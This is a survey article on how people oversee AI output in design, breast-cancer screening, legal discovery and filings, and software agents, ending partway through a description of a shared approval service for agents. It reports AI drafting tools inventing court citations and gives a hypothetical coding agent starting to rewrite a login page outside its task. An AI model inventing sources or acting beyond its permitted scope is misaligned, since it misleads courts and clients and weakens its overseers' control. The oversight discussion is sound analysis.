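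Two of the 20 optimizer-led participants said that the AI "took the lead and should take the responsibility". Another felt some ownership because the AI couldn't continue "without me working out those trials". That participant was in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal definition, since the AI could not produce a design without the trials, but supplying measurements isn't the same as deciding. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) gives the person more to decide. In each round, the algorithm offers several good but distinct alternatives, and an expert chooses which one to test. This is intended partly to improve accountability, and an engineer who chose one reactor shape over three others can at least be asked to explain the choice.

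## Designers who edit outputs and set rules for generative tools

An optimizer varies a few settings of a design that someone has already outlined, whereas a generative tool produces a whole screen or illustration from a written request. This gives designers more ways to respond. They can repair the result by hand, rewrite the request, or change the rules and examples behind it. Design researchers call all of these activities human-in-the-loop work, though they affect quite different things.

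Suppose a company's buttons are green with rounded corners, and a generative tool produces a screen with a square blue one. Three people might each deal with the mistake in their own way:

| Role | What the person does | What changes | Effect on the next screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Keeps the screen out of the data that trains a model | The model, once developers retrain it | The mistake becomes less likely if most of the remaining examples are right |
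| Teacher | Corrects the button and lets the tool use the correction | The tool's instructions, examples or scoring | The tool may produce a green button by itself |
| Editor | Corrects the button in the file | That file only | The mistake is as likely as before |

### Screening the data

So (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Design Cycles*, proposed a process for companies whose online products depend on machine learning. Such companies often test a prototype only once, on five to ten people, who tend to be kind to its makers. So replaces this test with a survey of real users, in a repeating cycle:

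1. The team makes prototypes during a sprint, a short period of work with a fixed end date.
2. Users see the prototypes online and rate them on 12 adjectives, three for each of four qualities: novelty, energy, simplicity and practical use.
3. The team calculates a score for each quality, and a quality engineer discards invalid responses, such as outliers and those from people who seem to agree with everything.
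4. Developers add the remaining responses to their data and update a model, which the team can use for quick simulations.
5. The team plans the next sprint around the qualities with the lowest scores. If simplicity did badly, it might reduce the number of steps needed to reach a user's personal page.

In So's account, the quality engineer is the human in the loop. The job differs from an annotator's because the users supply the ratings and the engineer only decides which ones count. The ratings also go straight to the designers, so the product can improve even if the model turns out to be useless.

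Discarding ratings as outliers can change what a team works on first. Suppose 180 users rate a prototype's simplicity at 4 out of 5, and 20 users who rely on screen magnifiers rate it at 1. The average is 3.7. If practical use scores 3.8 with both groups and the other qualities score higher, the team should work on simplicity first. But if the engineer discards the 20 low ratings as outliers, simplicity rises to 4.0 and practical use becomes the priority. A change in users' preferences may also first appear as a few odd-looking ratings, yet So expects the engineer to notice such changes early.

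Because So reports no trial of the process, there is no evidence that it leads to better products or better models. The survey has some support, because So developed it from 1,955 design evaluations and the four qualities accounted for 74% of the variation in people's answers.

If the blue button got into a prototype, the engineer could discard that screen's ratings. This would keep the model from learning from them, but it wouldn't fix the screen or show the model what a correct button looks like.

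### Teaching a tool by correcting it

Some apps now generate screens on demand, so a designer can't check them all before release. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, present a plugin for Figma, a program for designing interfaces, that lets designers shape such an app by correcting sample screens. They describe the problem using a generator and a standard. The generator is

$$y \sim G(x)$$

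which means that the tool *G*, given a request *x*, produces a screen *y* at random from the many it could have produced. The standard, *c*(*y*), is how well the designer thinks that screen fits the product's style. Designers can apply this standard to a screen in front of them but can't write all of it down. The aim is to change *G* so that screens with a high *c*(*y*) become more likely.

The designer sees only samples of what *G* can produce, and these can miss faults. GUIDE shows eight screens at a time. If 5% of the tool's screens have the wrong button, the chance that none of the eight has it is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%.

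The tool has access only to the parts of *c* that the designer's examples, guidelines and corrections reveal. A correction carries more information than a rejection. If the designer rejects the screen with the blue button, the fault could be anywhere on it, but if the designer only changes the button to green, the edit shows that the fault was the button's color.

In practice, the designer describes a screen, picks the best of the eight candidates, edits it and marks it as complete. GUIDE then makes three updates:

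- It adds the corrected screen to the examples that accompany each request.
- It keeps the version of a written style guide that produced the chosen candidate, and has a language model write four possible revisions based on the designer's edits.
- It adjusts a scoring model, which will later choose the best of eight candidates whenever a user of the finished app needs a screen.

GUIDE writes four revisions because a designer's correction can be ambiguous. Turning one button green might mean that every button should be green, that only the main button should be, or that this screen is an exception. The candidate the designer chooses next helps show which one the designer meant.

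GUIDE does not retrain the language model that generates the screens, because that would be too slow and expensive while a designer is working. "Teaching" here means changing the model's instructions and how GUIDE selects from its outputs, whereas learning from human preferences changes the model itself.

### How well GUIDE learned

The scoring model turns a screenshot into a list of numbers that represents its visual style. It averages the lists for the approved screens and scores a new screen by its cosine similarity, which measures how closely its list points in the same direction as the average. With lists of only two numbers, the average might be (0.8, 0.6). A screen at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96, and a screen at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.80, so GUIDE would pick the first.

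Lee and colleagues trained this scoring model on 2,071 screenshots from 52 phone apps, holding back six of the apps for testing. They had no designers' judgments of these screens, so they constructed pairs in which one screen should fit an app's style better than the other. They then compared the model with GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, on such pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

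| Better fit | Worse fit | Accuracy of GUIDE's scoring model | Compared with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen from the same app | Screen from another app | 91.3% | Behind (94.7%) |
| Original screen | An AI model's reconstruction of it | 82.4% | Ahead |
| Screen slightly restyled to resemble another app | Screen heavily restyled the same way | 72.7% | Ahead |

The second and third tests are closer to a designer's real problem, since a company is more likely to overlook a slightly wrong button than a screen from someone else's app. But GUIDE's model had been trained on the same kinds of pairs, while Luna had only instructions and example screens. The right answers are also assumptions, since a designer might occasionally prefer the reconstruction.

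Twelve interface designers from the researchers' professional network, with up to six years of experience, then tried the whole system. Each completed four screens for each of two apps. They then compared pairs of new screens, one from the original tool and one from the version they had taught, without knowing which was which. They preferred the taught version in 147 of 239 decided comparisons (61.5%). Eight of the 12 favoured it overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original.

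That is a modest improvement over an even split, and its cause is unclear because the taught version had four more example screens, a revised style guide and an adjusted scoring model, which the researchers didn't test separately. The designers' choices were also an imperfect signal of style, since some picked a candidate because its faults would be easy to fix. A wrong background colour, for instance, takes one change to correct, but the scoring model may count the choice as evidence that the designer prefers that background.

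Corrections didn't always carry over to later screens. One participant changed a button and saw the same change in the next set of screens, while another kept making edits that had no visible effect. Several wanted to attach a comment to an edit or set firm rules at the start. A rule that all buttons are green would handle the button case immediately, but no list of rules would cover everything in *c*.

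Two participants who started with the same app ended up with different tools, one with a lighter theme and the other with dark green headers. Neither had designed the app, so each had taught the tool their own interpretation of the app's style. A company with several designers would have to decide whose corrections count, which brings back the gatekeeper's problem.

### Architects who train an assistant

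In GUIDE, the tool has to infer the reason for a correction. *HI-TAM, a hybrid intelligence framework for training and adoption* (2024) describes an assistant that asks for the reason. The researchers first surveyed 41 building professionals, who wanted to work most closely with AI in early design and less closely in later stages such as construction.

Eight architects then trained a prototype to arrange the rooms on an office floor. They marked what they liked or disliked in a proposed plan and picked a reason from a list, such as an office being close to the window. Each reason became a goal for the next round. The program placed the rooms one at a time, each in the available spot that best satisfied the goals. The architects were adding rules to a search method that stayed the same throughout, though the researchers call this training.

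A designer can make a correction less ambiguous by choosing a reason from a list, but only if the list includes the right one. Two architects wanted to improve how people would move through the building or leave it in an emergency, but they couldn't express this as a goal. The assistant didn't use the reasons they gave aloud. In the button example, a designer could choose "wrong colour" from a menu but might not find "too formal for this brand".

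Goals also conflicted, as when one architect wanted the meeting rooms kept apart on a floor with too little space for it. The assistant satisfied 57% of the 30 goals set by another architect, who compared every plan with one they already had in mind, and 70% of the 27 goals set by an architect who judged each plan on its own merits.

Architects who were more willing to train the assistant were also more willing to adopt it, but eight people are too few to establish much. The researchers had also told the architects that the aim was to train a partner, not to produce the best design, which may have made them more patient than they would be on a real project.

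### Editing and curating

In *The role of large language models in UI/UX design*, Ahmed and Imran (2025) reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and early 2025. Most of the systems relied on written prompts without modifying the model. The studies generally recommended that designers "edit, validate, and refine" its output.

Editing has to be repeated for each new set of outputs. If a tool puts the wrong button on 10% of 500 screens, someone has to find and fix 50 screens, and the next 500 will need the same work. A prompt that specifies green rounded buttons may reduce the number of errors, but only for people who use that prompt.

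The common problems listed in the review include invented interface elements, faulty code and inconsistent results from the same prompt. Eighteen of the studies used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so these faults may be less frequent now. Other concerns depend less on the model. Designers may settle on a tool's first suggestion too early, and the suggestions tend towards generic patterns.

A curator selects and arranges what a tool produces. *DesignerlyLoop* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends this role to the model's reasoning. The system displays the steps between a designer's idea and the model's suggestion as separate notes, which the designer can edit, delete or regenerate. The edited notes become part of the model's next input, but the model itself doesn't change. The model generates the notes as text too, so they may not describe how it reached its suggestion.

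Twenty designers spent half an hour with this system and half an hour with a version without the feature. They rated their designs from the full system higher for both novelty and usefulness. Experts also rated those designs higher for usefulness and overall quality, but only the designers' own ratings showed a significant gain in novelty. One participant said that deleting the model's output was also a way of understanding it.

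### Which decisions designers want to keep

When designers work with an agent, they also have to decide which steps to hand over. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to imagine working with one. Participants went through a set of cards about a team designing a hiking app with an agent called Idy. At each problem, they suggested what Idy could do. Some cards then revealed the researchers' own idea under a flap, and participants criticized it.

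They imagined five roles for an agent:

- a coordinator that plans tasks and summarizes meetings
- a steward that files and retrieves reference material
- a guardian that keeps track of earlier ideas and warns when work drifts off course
- a reframer that offers counter-examples
- a catalyst that supplies starting points

The designers wanted to make the final creative decisions themselves. How much initiative they would accept from a tool depended on the situation. One participant welcomed unprompted ideas while exploring but not under pressure to finish. Several would let clients comment on a design but not change it. The designers wanted to use sketches, speech and notes on the image as well as written prompts, so that they could, for example, circle a button instead of describing where it is.

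These are opinions about an imaginary agent, and people may feel differently after using a real one. The paper describes all ten participants as professional designers, but seven gave their job as some kind of researcher.

### Noticing harm early

A designer can spot a blue button that doesn't match the company's other screens by comparing them. It is harder to notice that a button is missing, such as one that would let users overrule an automatic decision.

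In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) studied how designers deal with such problems. Eighteen designers, with 2 to 24 years of experience, each spent 20 minutes inventing an AI product for other designers, using generative tools they already knew. Each chose one value to guide the work, such as privacy, creativity or efficiency. They thought aloud as they worked and then gave a 45-minute interview.

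The designers found it easier to sense that something was wrong than to say what would be right instead. Sixteen of them struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete features. One felt uneasy about a tool's suggestion for giving users control and concluded that it offered "the appearance of choice without real agency". Noticing such problems early is useful because a sketch is much easier to change than a finished product.

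Thirteen of the 18 designers tended to accept suggestions too early because the suggestions sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One concept was supposed to support designers' autonomy but had no visible way to override its automatic checks. Another promoted sustainability without considering the computing it would require. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion tended to note more constraints and possible problems in their sketches.

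The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether generative tools make designers better or worse at recognizing harm. Asking the designers to focus on a single value may also have led them to overlook conflicts with other values.

### Skill and authorship

One participant in that study, with 12 years of experience, wondered what was left of their expertise if AI could handle typography, layout and colour. Another, with 20 years, said that their visual skills had become "evaluation and curation skills". That change is plausible for an experienced designer, but a beginner doesn't have the same experience to draw on. Ahmed and Imran report concerns that less experienced designers who rely heavily on language models will stop developing their skills. If judging good work depends on having made some, people who only curate may never become good at judging it. None of these studies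 followed designers long enough to test this.

Authorship is uncertain too. Ahmed and Imran list unclear ownership of AI-generated content among the legal concerns in the studies they reviewed. Designers can also lose track of their own contribution. One participant in a study by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues, who was working on a tool to support creativity, could no longer tell which ideas about creativity were their own and which were ChatGPT's.

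The fact that a designer edited a generated result doesn't show how much of it is the designer's work, because the amount of editing varies. In the GUIDE study, one participant averaged 7 edits per screen and another averaged 51.

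## Clinicians and lawyers who review AI output

Responsibility for a piece of work is clearer in medicine and law than in design. A radiologist decides whether a woman needs more tests after a breast scan, and a lawyer signs the brief that goes to court. Both have to answer for the result, whatever software contributed to it. The hardest errors for them to notice are omissions, such as a tumor that the software didn't mark or a precedent that a draft should have cited. Their chances of catching these errors depend partly on whether the work gives them a way to find out what they missed.

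### Sorting, marking and second reading

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and settle disagreements in a meeting or by asking a colleague. Guidelines from ECIBC, a European Commission initiative on breast cancer, conditionally recommend double reading over single reading. Double reading takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

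Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screenings. The AI systems in them did three different jobs:

| Job | What the AI system does | What the radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ("triage") | Scores each examination before anyone reads it, which determines how many radiologists will | The result of every examination that reaches them |
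| Marking | Highlights suspicious areas while a radiologist reads | Everything, since the system has no vote |
| Second reading | Gives its own verdict in place of one radiologist's | Their own verdict, and usually the outcome when the two verdicts differ |

Sorting can also mean that no radiologist reads some of the examinations. In several of the studies, the software cleared those it rated least risky, between 20% and 70% of the total. In one simulation on 14,772 Swedish scans, it cleared about half. Judging by the detection rates in the review, it would have missed 6 of the 127 cancers that double reading found, but would have called back fewer women for more tests (2.8% instead of 3.6%).

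When the software marks images, the radiologist keeps every decision, but the marks can affect where they look and how worried they are. Software used as a second reader has more formal power because somebody must look again when its result differs from the radiologist's. In one variant, a flag from either the radiologist or the software is enough for the clinic to call a woman back. In a German simulation, this raised the share of women called back from 13% to as much as 25%.

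Some clinics keep both radiologists and add the software as a third reader. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's output. If they decided against further tests but the software had flagged an area, two or three senior radiologists looked at that area and made the decision. When they called a woman back, a clinician told her that the software had prompted the recall.

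Sossavi and colleagues found that the number of cancers detected stayed roughly the same in all three jobs. Sorting reduced callbacks by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing the second radiologist had an uncertain effect on callbacks, and some of the time it saved may be spent settling disagreements. Marking seemed to raise detection by 31%, but this estimate comes from two studies, and the plausible range is from a 10% fall to a 91% rise.

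Most of the 13 studies were simulations, in which researchers ran software on old mammograms and combined its results with the readings radiologists had already given. A simulation can estimate how many readings a clinic would save, but not how radiologists act when they know the software's result, because the radiologists in these studies never saw it. A much larger trial of second reading has now begun in England, and will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the trial will test whether software can replace the second human reader.

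### How the MASAI trial changed the work

The best evidence so far comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden took part. A computer randomly assigned each woman's examination either to standard double reading or to a procedure with these steps:

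1. The AI system gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was below 10, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn the marks on at the end.
4. For the riskiest 1%, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
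5. A radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists before deciding.

MASAI therefore combined sorting with marking and removed most second readings. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10. The trial tested a redesigned workflow rather than the addition of a reviewer to an unchanged one, and its results can't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and look harder when they knew it was high-risk. They call this a "beneficial bias", but the benefit depends on the score being right. If an examination that shows a tumor scores 2, one radiologist reads it instead of two, and that radiologist has little reason to expect a tumor.

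Other arrangements have produced different results. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which both radiologists saw the software's marks. For mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but callbacks also rose and the number of readings did not fall. The study compared these women with earlier patients, not a randomized group. In Swedish and Hungarian studies that added AI to a single radiologist's reading, detection was only 4% to 5% higher than with double reading. A hospital that buys the software used in MASAI but keeps its old routine has no particular reason to expect MASAI's results.

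### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (January 2026), is the trial's latest publication. It reports the rate of interval cancers, the outcome the trial was designed to measure. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

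| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, so its sensitivity is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not call back.

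Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Their total reading time may not have fallen by 44%, because a reading with AI marks may take more or less time than one without.

The result for interval cancers supports a more cautious conclusion than the table suggests. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly meets the trial's standard but doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 centimeters (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

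The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may have been growing slowly enough to wait for the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, so finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Chance could also explain part of the gap. The evidence that the extra cancers were slow-growing or harmless is mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group, and no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The next round of screening should help clarify this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly found them earlier.

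The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The radiologists also knew which group each examination belonged to. A clinic with less experienced staff might do worse when it replaces two readers with one.

### Overruling the software

The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the AI system. It put 655 examinations in its highest-risk category, and the radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9%, overruling the system about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say, since calling back all 655 women would have added hundreds of false alarms. The number of overrides shows that the radiologists used their own judgment, but not whether each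 decision was correct.

European guidance supports this independence. In recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025, *ESR Essentials*) treat AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may accept or overrule without giving a reason in the report. They justify this by the lack of evidence that AI improves patients' long-term outcomes. That justification still largely holds, because MASAI's interval cancer results, which came after the recommendations, cover only two years and do not include deaths.

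Letting radiologists override the AI without explanation saves time and protects their authority, but it leaves the hospital with less to learn from. If radiologists at one clinic kept dismissing a certain kind of mark, their written reasons might reveal a fault in the software or a gap in their training. The recommendations call for close monitoring of callbacks, biopsies and detected cancers after a clinic adopts AI, which would show a change but not necessarily its cause.

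Overrides in MASAI also didn't change the software, because the trial used the same version throughout, but the radiologists may have learned. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to working with the software and came to trust it more as they learned the test results of women they had called back. The change is small enough that it could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, though, MASAI contained a feedback loop in which the radiologists adapted.

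### Lawyers who train a document classifier

Lawyers were training AI software with their own judgments well before generative tools appeared. In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side has to give the other the documents that bear on the dispute, which can mean searching millions of emails at a large company. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the lawyers decide how far down the ranking to read.

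Human-in-the-loop here means almost the same as it does in machine learning. The lawyer is an annotator, and in some systems the program selects the examples for the lawyer to label, as in active learning. The main difference is that the labels are used for one lawsuit, and the lawyer who supplies them has to defend the outcome in court.

The first court approval came in February 2012, from Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. Both sides accepted the use of the software but disagreed about how to use it. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, accepted the following procedure:

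1. Senior lawyers for MSL label a random sample of 2,399 documents. They add others that they have chosen by judgment or found by keyword, including 4,000 found with the plaintiffs' own keywords.
2. The software learns from these labels and scores the remaining documents from 0 to 100.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers check at least 500 more documents to see whether the software is still finding new kinds of relevant material.
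4. The lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software has rejected, to make sure that it contains nothing highly relevant.

MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an expected cost of \$200,000. Peck refused to set a limit before anyone had seen the results, calling the proposal a "pig in a poke". He also said that more rounds could be added to the seven if the software had not stabilized.

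MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it labeled, including irrelevant ones, except those protected by legal privilege. Peck had insisted on something like this from the start so that the plaintiffs could object if MSL was training the software badly. Few annotators have an opponent checking their labels. The plaintiffs objected to the procedure anyway, but a district judge upheld it that April, as *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports.

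### Estimating what the search missed

Lawyers measure such a search by its recall, the share of relevant documents it found. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity. MASAI needed two years of follow-up for missed cancers to appear, but a lawyer can look for missed documents straight away by sampling the discarded ones.

Suppose a search finds 9,500 relevant documents and discards 100,000. The lawyers read 1,000 of the discarded documents, chosen at random, and find that 5 are relevant. That is 0.5% of the sample, so the whole discarded pile probably contains about 500:

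$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found} + \text{missed}} = \frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 500} = 95\%$$

Five documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 160 to 1,160 relevant documents in the pile, which puts recall between 89% and 98%.

The sample of 2,399 in Peck's case comes from a similar calculation. It is large enough to estimate any percentage among three million documents to within two percentage points, or 60,000 documents, which is a wide margin when relevant documents are rare. Even if the lawyers found nothing relevant in a sample of that many discarded documents, up to about 0.125% of the discarded documents could still be relevant. That would be around 3,750 documents if nearly all three million had been discarded.

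Sampling also can't reveal a mistake that the lawyers make consistently. If they think complaints about client assignments are unrelated to discrimination, they will label those emails irrelevant both in training and in the final sample, and the estimated recall will be misleadingly high. Giving the other side access to the labels guards against this better than a larger sample does. Recall also counts every document equally, although one missed email from an executive could matter more than the other 499.

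*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the main comparison with human review. It uses results from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. On five search requests, two teams using software found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. Team members had read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. The human reviewers in the comparison missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, according to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*. The software's clearest advantage was that it selected far fewer irrelevant documents than the human reviewers did.

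The study shows what good teams could do with the software, not what a typical law firm would achieve, and one of the two teams was Cormack's own. Still, its results undermined the assumption that having a person read every document is the safest method. Grossman and Cormack also cite an older study in which paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found 20%. People cannot detect such a gap by looking only at the documents a search finds.

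### Lawyers who check generated filings

Lawyers now also use generative tools to research the law and draft documents for court. These tools sometimes produce citations to court decisions that don't exist, with plausible names and dates. Lawyers are responsible for catching these before filing, so their role is to review finished output.

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before AI tools existed. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. This advice is sensible but leaves much to the lawyer's judgment, and courts have been dealing with failures to check.

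In June 2026, an Ontario lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay the province's law society \$31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, presumably for cases of this kind. In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

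A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a case that a federal judge in New York had ended as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations. In October, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly \$39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, and noted that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

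A Delaware case from November shows how a check can fail even when several people are responsible for it. Three lawyers were involved in a brief filed in federal court in 2025. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice in the court and familiar with its rules, whom lawyers from elsewhere often need. The court itself discovered that the brief cited authorities invented by an AI system. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct, but issued \$3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

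If the brief could not be filed without the local lawyer's approval, he was in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal definition. But a reviewer who gets a document just before the deadline has little time to look up its citations, and refusing to file may hurt the client more than a doubtful citation would. The judge considered separately whether the lawyer was responsible for the brief and how much opportunity he had to catch the error, two questions that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. He was responsible for the brief, so he had broken the rules. He may have escaped a fine because he had less opportunity to catch the error and had accepted the blame.

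Adding reviewers may not help if each can assume another has checked the output. In MASAI's double reading, both radiologists had to examine the images. A law firm could do something similar by assigning each citation to a named person, who must open the cited decision and record that they did.

When MSL's lawyers relabeled an email, the software could change the ranking of thousands of others. Deleting an invented case from a draft normally doesn't train the model that wrote it, just as a designer's edit to one file doesn't change the tool that produced it. A firm can ban the tool, change its instructions or buy one that links each citation to a legal database, but somebody has to decide that separately from correcting the draft.

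### Checking a citation and checking an argument

An invented case is the easiest kind of error to catch, because a lawyer can search for it in a database and find that it isn't there. Other errors take more work:

| Question | How a lawyer can check it |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Look it up |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text |
| Is it still good law? | Check whether later decisions or statutes have changed it |
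| Does it support the point? | Read it, including the facts and the issue the court had to decide |
| Is the argument sound, and does it deal with the best authority on the other side? | Research the question independently |

Suppose a draft says that a landlord must give a tenant 30 days' notice and cites a real decision that contains those words. The court may have been describing one lease, or summarizing an argument it went on to reject. The citation would pass the first two checks, and possibly the third, but the client would get bad advice.

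The deeper checks also use up much of the time that the tool saves. If a brief cites 20 decisions, looking them up might take 20 minutes, at a minute each. Reading them at half an hour each would take ten hours. A lawyer under pressure can look up the decisions without reading them and still truthfully report having verified every citation.

Sanctions are a poor measure of how well lawyers review AI output. Opponents and judges can prove that a cited case doesn't exist, but a weak argument built on real cases usually loses without leading to a sanction. If AI tools stop inventing cases, sanctions may fall even if lawyers check the reasoning no more carefully than before.

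Relevant court decisions missing from an AI-generated brief are even harder to detect. Lawyers can sample the documents that a search discarded, and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually. A generated brief does not list the decisions that the tool passed over, so a lawyer who reads only the draft cannot estimate what is missing. The opposing lawyer may find a missing decision, but only after the brief has gone to the judge.

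## Engineers and mathematicians who direct AI agents

An AI agent works in many steps, and some of them take effect before anyone sees the finished work, whereas a generated legal brief is a single document that has no effect until someone files it. A programming agent can delete files, install software or send data to an outside server while its user is away. The people who direct agents can therefore intervene at several points, from the first instruction to the final check.

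### One software task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel orders, and an engineer gives the job to an agent.

| Point in the task | What the engineer does | If the engineer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writes that customers can cancel any order that hasn't shipped, with a refund to the original card | The agent has no task |
| Permissions | Lets the agent edit the project's files and run tests, but not change the live customer database | The product's default settings apply |
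| Plan | Reads the agent's list of intended changes and sends it back because it omits the confirmation email | The agent waits |
| Question | Decides what should happen when half an order has shipped | The agent waits |
| Permission prompt | Allows or refuses a command that installs a payment library | The agent waits |
| Interruption | Stops the agent when it starts rewriting the login page | The agent carries on |
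| Acceptance | Reads the new code, tries a cancellation and adds the code to the shop's software | The shop's software stays as it was |

By Baum and Laux's definitions, the engineer supervises in advance when setting permissions, is in the loop for the plan and the prompts, and is on the loop while the agent works. When the agent finishes, the engineer is a reviewer, like the lawyer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divided work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four user prompts, each of which led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of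 output. Reading all the output from such a session would take about 40 minutes at an ordinary pace.

Knowing the subject seems to help. Sessions with novices reached "verified success", meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, which need not include programming. Someone who has handled refunds, for instance, is more likely to think of the half-shipped order. But an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who gave clear instructions and confirmed the results may have scored well on both. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

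### How to build an approval gate

A company can write an approval rule into each agent's own program. If it has 20 agents, it then has 20 versions of the rule to find and change whenever the policy changes. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a single approval service that all the agents share. If the shop's agent needed to add a column to the live database, the service would work like this:

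1. The agent recognizes that the step meets a preset condition, such as high cost, low confidence or a legal requirement, and sends the service a request.
2. The service compares the request with a rubric, which sets out what it can decide automatically and what needs a person.
3. If the request needs a person, the service looks up who currently holds the right role, such as the engineer responsible for the database. It contacts them by text message, Slack or email, depending on the urgency.
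4. That person sees the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any limits that apply.
5. They approve, reject or defer the action, or in some cases add information. The agent either keeps asking the service for the result or receives it automatically, then continues accordingly.
6. The service records the outcome and whether a person or the system decided it.

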